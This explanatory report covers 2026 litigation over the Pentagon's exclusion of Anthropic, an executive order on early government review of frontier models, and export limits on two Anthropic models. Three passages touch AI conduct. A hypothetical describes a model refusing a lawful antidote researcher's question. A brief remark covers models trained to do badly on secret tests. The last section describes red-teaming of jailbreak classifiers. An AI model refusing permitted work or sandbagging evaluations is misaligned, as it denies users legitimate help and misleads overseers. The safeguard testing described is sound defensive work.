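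By September, officials were publicly contradicting one another about Anthropic. Lutnick, whose department had ordered the company in June to cut off foreign users of two models, said it was "back on the right side" and added, "We trust Anthropic." The next day, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and its contractors. Anthropic had been giving its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House, where Amodei had poor personal relations (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

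The district court struck down the exclusion under section 3252 in August, along with the president's instruction, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 in September. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Civilian agencies may buy Claude again, and defence contractors may use it for their other customers, but not for their work for the Pentagon.

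## Two courts on whether the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was lawful

Anthropic sued over the two exclusions in two courts on March 9, 2026. It challenged the section 3252 exclusion, Trump's instruction to agencies and Hegseth's post in the federal trial court in San Francisco. It had to challenge the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the only court Congress allows to hear such cases, within 60 days of notice. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on largely the same facts.

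### The two statutes

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. A typical case would be a foreign supplier that hides code in a radio so that its government can listen in. Section 4713 followed in 2018, with small changes of wording that became important in Anthropic's case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the elements of the first statute, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit those of the second:

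| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more widely |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
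| The effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation |
| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent |

Both statutes require the secretary to make two written findings: that national security calls for the exclusion because it would lower the supply-chain risk, and that he has no milder measure reasonably available. Under Section 3252, he must also tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work.

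Section 4713 normally requires an agency to give a company notice and a chance to respond before it decides, but Hegseth acted first. The statute allows this if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, provided the agency then gives notice and hears the company as soon as practicable.

### How the courts ruled

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's instruction, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 exclusion. The order restored the situation as of February 27 but still allowed the Pentagon to replace Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

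Anthropic also asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, and on April 8 Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful, and they sped up the case because they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Blanche was therefore premature in calling the ruling a "resounding victory for military readiness", as MeriTalk reported. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* added that the court had avoided ruling on a government argument that the statute gives it no power to suspend an exclusion.

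In her 59-page final decision in August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252. The government argued that there was nothing for a court to review in Hegseth's post because it had no legal effect. Lin disagreed, because the post told companies to stop dealing with Anthropic "effective immediately", Hegseth never withdrew it, and the Pentagon could have enforced it by quietly declining to renew contracts with companies that disobeyed.

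Anthropic lost its claim, which cited the steel seizure case, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin reasoned that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant purchasing laws only in passing. She still barred agencies from carrying out the instruction because it was retaliatory and gave the company no hearing. Her decision therefore leaves open whether a president may tell all agencies to avoid a supplier for a legitimate reason.

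In September Katsas, joined by Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's objections to the section 4713 exclusion, and Henderson dissented. Many outside groups and individuals filed briefs in that case, including employees of OpenAI and Google, but only Thayer supported the government.

### Whether a declared limit is a supply-chain risk

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin held that Congress had aimed the statute at "covert acts or hacks", not at a company's openly stated position on a contract. She cited a 2010 Senate report, which described suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code, and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions, which referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

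As a fallback, the government argued that a company this hostile might later turn to sabotage. Lin found nothing to support the inference that a company that disagreed openly would tamper secretly. Many defence suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, and Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If distrust alone were enough, she wrote, Congress's limits on the secretary's power would be meaningless.

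Katsas began with the model instead of the contract. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. These restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and the disagreement over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure what Claude would do. He concluded that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk that section 4713 covers. At the May 19 hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he had said that even without the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off, the Pentagon was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable."

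The two courts interpreted differently worded statutes, so each could be right about its own. Section 4713 refers to "any person", which can include an American company that is not "an adversary", the term in the other statute. Section 4713 also uses "manipulate" where the other statute uses "subvert". "Subvert" implies bad intent, but an engineer can manipulate a setting innocently. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in section 4713's list, and a company might "extract data", another item, for commercial reasons. A court could infer from this wording that section 4713 does not always require malice.

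But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the January 6 riot, the Supreme Court considered a law against altering or destroying records that also punished anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. The Court limited that phrase to interference with records and other evidence. Katsas had himself favoured a narrow reading when the case was before the D.C. Circuit. Read the same way, "otherwise manipulate" would cover tampering that resembles sabotage or the planting of malicious code, but not a developer's ordinary decisions about how its product behaves.

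Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for taking key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's statements point to different threats. He acknowledged that such statements are not decisive, and many judges give them little weight. But they matter more when a word has several ordinary meanings, as "manipulate" does.

Henderson thought section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion. At the hearing she said she could see no evidence of malice, according to Law&Crime. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reported that she called the exclusion a "spectacular overreach". She would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute, so her dissent did not address the free-speech claim. Her approach would have left more room for Congress, which could amend section 4713 to cover suppliers' usage limits but could not fix a First Amendment violation by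 changing the statute.

### A vendor that discloses its refusals

Suppose a company sells the Army a model for planning laboratory work, and the manual states that the company trained the model not to explain how to make nerve agents. An Army chemist developing an antidote asks how a particular agent is made. Her research is lawful, but the model refuses to answer.

The majority's reasoning seems to cover this company. It built a restriction into its product that stopped a government user from doing lawful work, and the Army cannot be sure what else the model will refuse. The company was honest about all of this, but so was Anthropic, and the majority still ruled against Anthropic.

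There is a sensible argument for treating even a disclosed refusal as a risk, because the buyer learns that a limit exists but not exactly where the model will apply it. The pilot of a drone that cannot fly above 400 feet knows what to expect. A trained refusal is less precise, and a chemist who is refused an answer might get one by rephrasing her question. That is a problem for an army that relies on the model, whatever the seller's motives.

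However, this is a reliability problem, and Congress wrote section 4713 to address sabotage and manipulation. If trained refusals meet the definition, the Pentagon could exclude almost any large developer, including those it turned to after Anthropic. A developer's main protection would then be the requirement for written findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but courts tend to defer to the secretary on both.

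CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, called the D.C. Circuit's decision "troubling" because it widened the conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

A later court could read the decision more narrowly, as requiring both a built-in refusal and a dispute over what the vendor will allow. The company in the example would then risk exclusion only if it argued with the Army. Even this reading would discourage suppliers from raising concerns, because one executive's question about an operation was part of the case against Anthropic.

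The majority's reasoning also does not fit well with what the Pentagon had asked for. Katsas said the risk came from Claude's training, but the Pentagon had demanded a contract term, which would not have changed the model. The government's lawyers made a similar point to Lin, arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version to reflect its own moral judgements, whatever the contract said. Signing might have given the Pentagon more reason to trust Anthropic, and a claim for breach of contract if Claude refused lawful work. But if the danger was that Claude had been trained to refuse, the Pentagon should have asked for a different model.

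### The contract term or the criticism

The courts disagreed most directly about the government's motive. Both accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy and that the government's measures were serious enough to count as retaliation if that advocacy had caused them.

Katsas found no causal connection. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and wanted to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and it acted only after Anthropic rejected the term. Katsas acknowledged the "pungent statements" in Hegseth's post but thought the post was mainly about the refusal.

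Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's usage limits for two years, while praising its work and giving it high security clearances. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the negotiations reached the press. She also relied on Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company posed a greater risk. The Ninth Circuit had recently held that a few hostile remarks in talking points did not prove retaliation, but Lin found this case different because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language in the orders themselves.

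The timing cannot settle the question, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the term and criticised the government's position. Some of the other evidence favours Katsas. Hegseth first threatened the exclusion two days before that statement, and he tied it to the contract term, so Anthropic could presumably have avoided it by signing. Lin also read the memorandum rather generously when she treated publicity as the principal reason for the exclusion. Michael listed four things that had raised the risk:

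- Anthropic's insistence on restrictions that go beyond the law;
- its supposed demand for a role in approving operations;
- its hostility in the press;
- an executive's question about a military operation.

Only the third is clearly about public speech.

But under the test Lin applied, Anthropic only had to show that speech was a substantial factor, not necessarily the main one. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The memorandum is strong evidence that speech was a factor because it is the government's own written explanation. The government said it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in silence, but Lin found that it had not proved this. Katsas saw no link between speech and exclusion, so he did not need to decide whether the government had met that burden.

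Lin was also judging broader measures, including ones that stopped the housing finance regulator from using Claude and a chipmaker from selling to Anthropic. A military contract term does not explain those measures, and they look much more like punishment than the section 4713 exclusion does. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between the courts.

The breadth of the measures also affected which legal test Lin used. When the government acts as a customer, courts balance a contractor's speech against the government's interests, a test the government can more easily win. Lawfare reported that at a hearing before the August decision, Lin asked whether this test would still apply if officials wanted to deter onlookers. The government's lawyer said it would, at least if the message was aimed at other contractors. Lin also asked whether the government could end a contract solely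 to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. She decided that the balancing test did not apply, because a ban on private companies' dealings with each other is an exercise of sovereign power, and added that Anthropic would win even if it did.

Both judges also cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic to support their conclusions. Lin considered Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael's "very close" email and the later talks about Mythos inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating after Amodei's essay showed that it was not punishing him for his views.

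Both inferences are reasonable, and together they suggest another explanation. An agency that neither feared sabotage nor cared much about criticism might still threaten exclusion to get the contract term it wanted, then carry out the threat to show it was serious. This would not be retaliation for advocacy, but it would be hard to justify under section 4713, which allows exclusions to reduce supply-chain risk and does not mention improving the government's bargaining position.

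### Notice and milder measures

Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. A company has no constitutional right to a good reputation, but due process applies when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal benefit, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. A hearing might also have prevented a mistake, because Anthropic could have explained that it cannot disable or alter a deployed model. The government claimed otherwise in Michael's court declaration of March 17 but dropped the claim in the next one, on March 24.

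Katsas thought the Pentagon had done enough by notifying Anthropic promptly and then giving it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. Anthropic received its letters on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, though it told the court that it did not see the section 4713 determination itself until March 19. The Pentagon heard Anthropic's objections afterwards and confirmed the exclusion in June. An earlier hearing might still have changed the outcome, because the Pentagon would have been easier to persuade before Hegseth publicly announced the decision and before it had spent three months defending that decision in two courts.

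The D.C. Circuit had taken a stricter view of notice in another case five weeks earlier. On August 18 it held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, the court required advance notice unless the government could show a particular need for urgency. The two cases may differ because section 4713 expressly allows an agency to act first in urgent cases, and because the United States was at war when Hegseth did so. Still, the Pentagon had given itself six months to remove Claude, and Lin saw no urgency in concerns about future versions, since the Pentagon decides when to install them. A win on notice alone might not have helped Anthropic much, since in Hesai's case the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the label in place.

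Lin also found that Hegseth had considered milder measures only as a formality. He stated that none were available, but the record contained no discussion of any. His six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the explanation that section 3252 requires. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, kept the version it had already tested, or limited the model to low-risk work. The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. This is a better argument, because a prime contractor chooses its own software. But Michael had not given that reason in his memorandum, and Lin noted that rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred.

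The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research, did it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved the work to his office, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. Michael finished the assessment one business day after Hegseth's announcement, which suggested to Lin that he was justifying a decision Hegseth had already made.

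### How far judges should defer

The government's lawyers relied mainly on Hegseth's expertise. In a brief quoted by Law&Crime, they argued that judicial deference is "at its apex" for predictions about national security. Katsas and Rao seemed to agree at the hearing, where they questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September they held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

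Lin also accepted that she owed the government deference, but she wanted some factual basis for the prediction. Even Thayer, who thought she had undervalued the military's concerns, agreed that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review.

How much deference Hegseth deserved depends on which part of his decision is at issue. The Pentagon is better placed than a judge to predict whether Anthropic might one day deliver a model that fails in combat. Whether Anthropic can reach a model already running on a military network is a question of technical fact, and the company's evidence on it went unanswered. The meaning of "manipulate" is a question of law. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must answer such questions themselves and may not accept an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. The majority's argument is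 therefore strongest where it defers to Hegseth's view of the danger, but that deference cannot show that Congress meant section 4713 to cover a danger of this kind.

### Appeals and what each party may do now

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quoted Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with precedent and with Lin's decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarised its warning that American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

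The full court rehears a case only if a majority of its active judges vote to, which is rare. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely here because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the panel's division and its broad reading of a rarely interpreted statute also improve Anthropic's chances. The petition was still pending as of November 20. If the court refuses, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

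The government's April appeal of the preliminary injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, which put it on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. To overturn Lin's August decision, the government must separately appeal the final judgment. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, and if it agreed with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to step in.

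For now, the two rulings leave the parties in these positions:

- **The Pentagon** may keep Claude out of its contracts and subcontracts under section 4713. It may not enforce the section 3252 exclusion or Hegseth's wider ban. It is also free to withdraw the remaining exclusion and sign a new contract with Anthropic.
- **Civilian agencies** may buy Claude or prefer a competitor for ordinary reasons such as price and quality. They may not drop Claude because of Trump's instruction.
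- **Defence contractors** must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon, unless they get a waiver. They may use it for other customers and may sell to Anthropic.
- **Anthropic** may keep its two limits and go on criticising the government. Neither court said that it had to accept the "all lawful purposes" term.

Lin's decision changes little inside the Pentagon, because section 4713 covers almost everything that section 3252 did and more. Its main effect is to protect Anthropic's much larger business with civilian agencies and private companies. Even if the full D.C. Circuit struck down the remaining exclusion, the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude. If the court objected only to the procedure, the Pentagon could also issue a new exclusion after giving Anthropic notice and explaining why milder measures would not work. If the court adopted Henderson's reading of the statute,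 a new exclusion would be harder to justify, because the Pentagon would need evidence that Anthropic, or someone else, might deliberately tamper with Claude.

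## The June 2026 order on early government access to new models

While the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, the administration was changing its policy on AI releases in response to the company's Mythos model. Trump's officials had mostly let developers decide when a model was ready. Mythos could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, which gave officials a reason to examine the next such model before its release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to models with these capabilities. The order sets no penalty for declining, but within a month OpenAI had held back a model at the White House's request.

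The government was already testing some models before release. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving early access since 2024 to what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside Commerce. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Commerce signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The June order added a classified test and a role for the NSA.

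### The draft Trump declined to sign

Trump was supposed to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

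David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI and crypto adviser, had called Trump that morning. One official said the call "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American developers. Kahn (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also lobbied against signing. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk also opposed the order and that OpenAI supported it.

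Others in Trump's coalition wanted more oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favoured signing the order, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had called for mandatory testing. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug".

The abandoned draft included a sentence disclaiming any licensing requirement, and the order Trump signed 12 days later repeats it word for word. The main known change was the timetable. The draft reportedly asked developers to submit models at least 90 days before release, while the final order allows access for up to 30 days. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would delay products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

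The shorter review period also means testers have fewer models to examine at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. With 90-day reviews, testers would have had about six models to examine at any time, compared with about two under 30-day reviews.

However, the draft's 90 days reportedly ended at a model's release, while the final order's 30 days end when the model goes to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public does. If a developer gave a model to the government on March 1 and to a group of banks and hospitals on March 31, and those partners tested it for six weeks, the public would get it in mid-May, about 75 days after the government did. The order does not limit how long the partners may have a model before its public release.

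### What the order asks of developers

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA, the Pentagon and two White House offices.

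Only cyber capabilities count under this definition, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was only mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The tests are secret, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to do badly on them but also prevents developers from checking whether their models are over the threshold. They have to ask the government, which is the first thing the voluntary framework is supposed to let them do. Anthropic has to ask an agency within the department that has excluded it as a supply-chain risk.

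A developer with a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners. The order does not define trusted partners, but it says their early access should promote secure innovation and help protect critical infrastructure. For example, a power company could use the model to find and repair flaws in its software before criminals get access to it. The order does not say who makes the final decision when the government objects to a partner the developer wants.

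A say over which partners get early access has some commercial value for the developer, because organisations that test a model early may become paying customers. Another section of the order directs CISA to help agencies, states, rural hospitals and community banks obtain covered frontier models "where appropriate". The developer may also learn how its model performed on the classified tests.

The effect on federal contracts is less certain. The order promises participants no preference, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) found no confirmed procurement conditions attached to the scheme. But companies probably had contracts in mind. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that when they met officials in August, they were offering ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". Letting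 the NSA test its models would also make a developer harder to accuse of the "pattern of conduct" for which the June 5 national security memorandum tells agencies to drop a supplier.

Early access has drawbacks besides delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that participants might face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and the results of internal attempts to make it misbehave. It added that collecting these details in federal systems would create a target for hackers.

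### What the government can do if a developer declines

The order itself gives the government no way to punish a refusal or stop a release. Section 3(c) says nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A commentary in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. If so, the disclaimer adds little protection for developers.

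The disclaimer is also narrower than the administration has suggested. It only prevents officials from claiming that section 3 gives them the power to require licenses, whereas a White House official told Axios in July that the order bars mandatory licensing. Commerce does not need section 3 to restrict an export, and section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored the disclaimer. Trump could remove the disclaimer by signing another order.

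A developer that stays out is therefore subject to the same laws as one that joins, but officials will probably view it less favorably and give it less warning of their concerns. Joining does not guarantee protection from government action either. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls against two models from Anthropic, which already had a testing agreement with CAISI.

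If Commerce restricted a model solely because its developer had declined a voluntary review, the developer could argue that Commerce had abused the export statute. But Commerce would presumably cite the model's capabilities instead, and courts have little power to question its judgement of them.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI said in the week of the order that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Its next model, GPT-5.6, was ready later that month, before the framework existed. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release it at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before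 its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

On June 24 Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two days later OpenAI released three versions as a limited preview, the most capable of which was Sol. About 20 organisations got access, and their names remained undisclosed, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

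Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that list. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it merely told officials who its customers were. TechSpot, citing reporting by The Information, said the administration would approve customers case by case.

CAISI then carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had hoped for a gap of a "couple of weeks". A White House official denied any approval in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with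 the companies".

The government's request changed who could use GPT-5.6 during those 13 days. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to the model because of the government's tests, so the delay's effect on security is unclear. CAISI may have confirmed that the safeguards worked, or it may have found problems that OpenAI fixed without announcing it.

OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, and some of the evidence supports that. It began discussing the release with officials before Commerce acted against Anthropic. It also publicly criticised the arrangement, writing that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default". According to The Information, Altman told employees that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible.

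But Altman's reasoning also suggests that he expected a refusal to cause a longer delay. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and now Lutnick wanted to know whether the government had approved OpenAI's. Altman could see the risk without Lutnick having to make a threat. Since OpenAI agreed, nobody knows what the government would have done if the company had refused.

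Most of this happened outside the order's procedures. The NSA had not yet set its threshold, and CAISI did the testing, although the order gives Commerce only a consulting role. The order also does not mention asking a developer to withhold a model from the public. Officials made that request even though, by the White House's own account, they had no power to insist on it.

### The unpublished framework

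The framework was due by August 1. On August 3 a White House official said it was complete but would not say what it contained or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework is not classified, but the White House chose to withhold it. The order does require the tests to be classified, which might explain why the threshold is secret.

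Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed at White House meetings on August 4, whom Axios interviewed for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They described these terms:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions.
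- During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- Open models are exempt, and the framework says that nothing in it restricts them once they have been released.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Tests of these models are more informative, because a developer may still change an early version considerably. But testers would find any serious problem only after the developer had planned its launch, when fixing it would be most disruptive.

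The reported framework's definition seems to differ from the order's. Trump told the NSA to set a threshold for cyber capabilities that would apply to any kind of model, while the reported framework covers national security risks in general and excludes open models. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model or block a dangerous user but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But a voluntary American review could do little about Chinese open models, and reviewing only American ones would put their developers at a disadvantage.

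It is not entirely clear which developers have joined. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Nolan (2026) reported that the companies at the August 4 meeting had agreed to the arrangement. The government does not appear to have published a list of participants, a list of the models it has reviewed, or figures on how long reviews take.

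The release of GPT-6 Astra in September shows why such a list would be useful. OpenAI again began with a limited group of organisations and planned to add paying customers within days. It had slowed the release for extra safety tests because it thought the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributed these decisions to OpenAI and did not mention a government review, though one may have taken place. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has staggered a launch for its own reasons or at the government's request.

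Secrecy also favours the large companies that officials briefed. A start-up whose first frontier model proved unusually good at hacking would have to decide whether to ask for a review without knowing what security the government expects or who would see the model. Semafor predicted this difficulty for companies that were not at the meeting. The large developers could also influence the terms. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had jointly commented on a draft and won a point about A/B testing, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product to compare them.

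*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish the framework. Several senators had already written to ask for details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It was unclear, for example, whether a developer that joins may also share its model with foreign governments, some of which run their own safety tests.

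### Too weak, or a licence in disguise

Another commentary in Just Security praised the plan for a government test that could show when a model had become dangerous, but argued that Trump had undermined it by making the review optional. The developers with the most reason to avoid a review are those with something to hide and those too far behind to accept a month's delay. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers declined, the definition was too narrow or 30 days was too short to find the risks. AI Now objected that the public would not learn about harmful capabilities even when a review found them.

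People who saw the order as a disguised licensing system based that view more on officials' actions than on the order's text. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Conner argued that the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI's limited release and the secret framework together gave Trump control over when companies may release models and who gets them first. He imagined officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee, or holding back a model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested released its own. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders could not have checked who was approved for GPT-5.6 because the list of partners was secret.

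The James Madison Institute had made a similar argument from the right before Trump signed the order. It warned that a regulatory choke point, however well meant, would become a political tool for later administrations, and it preferred CAISI's voluntary tests. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions on American releases would help Chinese developers. A 13-day delay is unlikely to do much damage by itself. The uncertainty could matter more, because a company that does not know whether a review will take two weeks or three months cannot promise customers a release date.

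Both criticisms can be right. A developer willing to risk the government's displeasure can ignore the order, while one that depends on federal contracts or fears an export restriction may feel it has to comply. The scheme then puts the most pressure on the companies with the most to lose from angering the government, which are not necessarily those with the most dangerous models.

A conventional licensing law would usually require the government to apply published criteria, decide by a deadline and give reasons that a court could review. OpenAI had none of these protections in June. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought even a modest written process was worth its drawbacks, because the government would seek access to powerful models anyway, and without one would do so privately, on terms it set case by case. If the framework were published, developers would at least know what officials expect of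 them, but Commerce could still use its export powers against a model that had already been through review.

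## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. Lutnick lifted the requirement in two steps, on June 26 and June 30, and Fable returned to the public on July 1.

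### The release and the tests before it

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for requests that look dangerous. If a user asked about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

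Fable's safeguards had tested well. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. A jailbreak is a technique that gets round a model's safeguards, and a "universal" jailbreak opens up a whole range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside partner sent Fable harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests.

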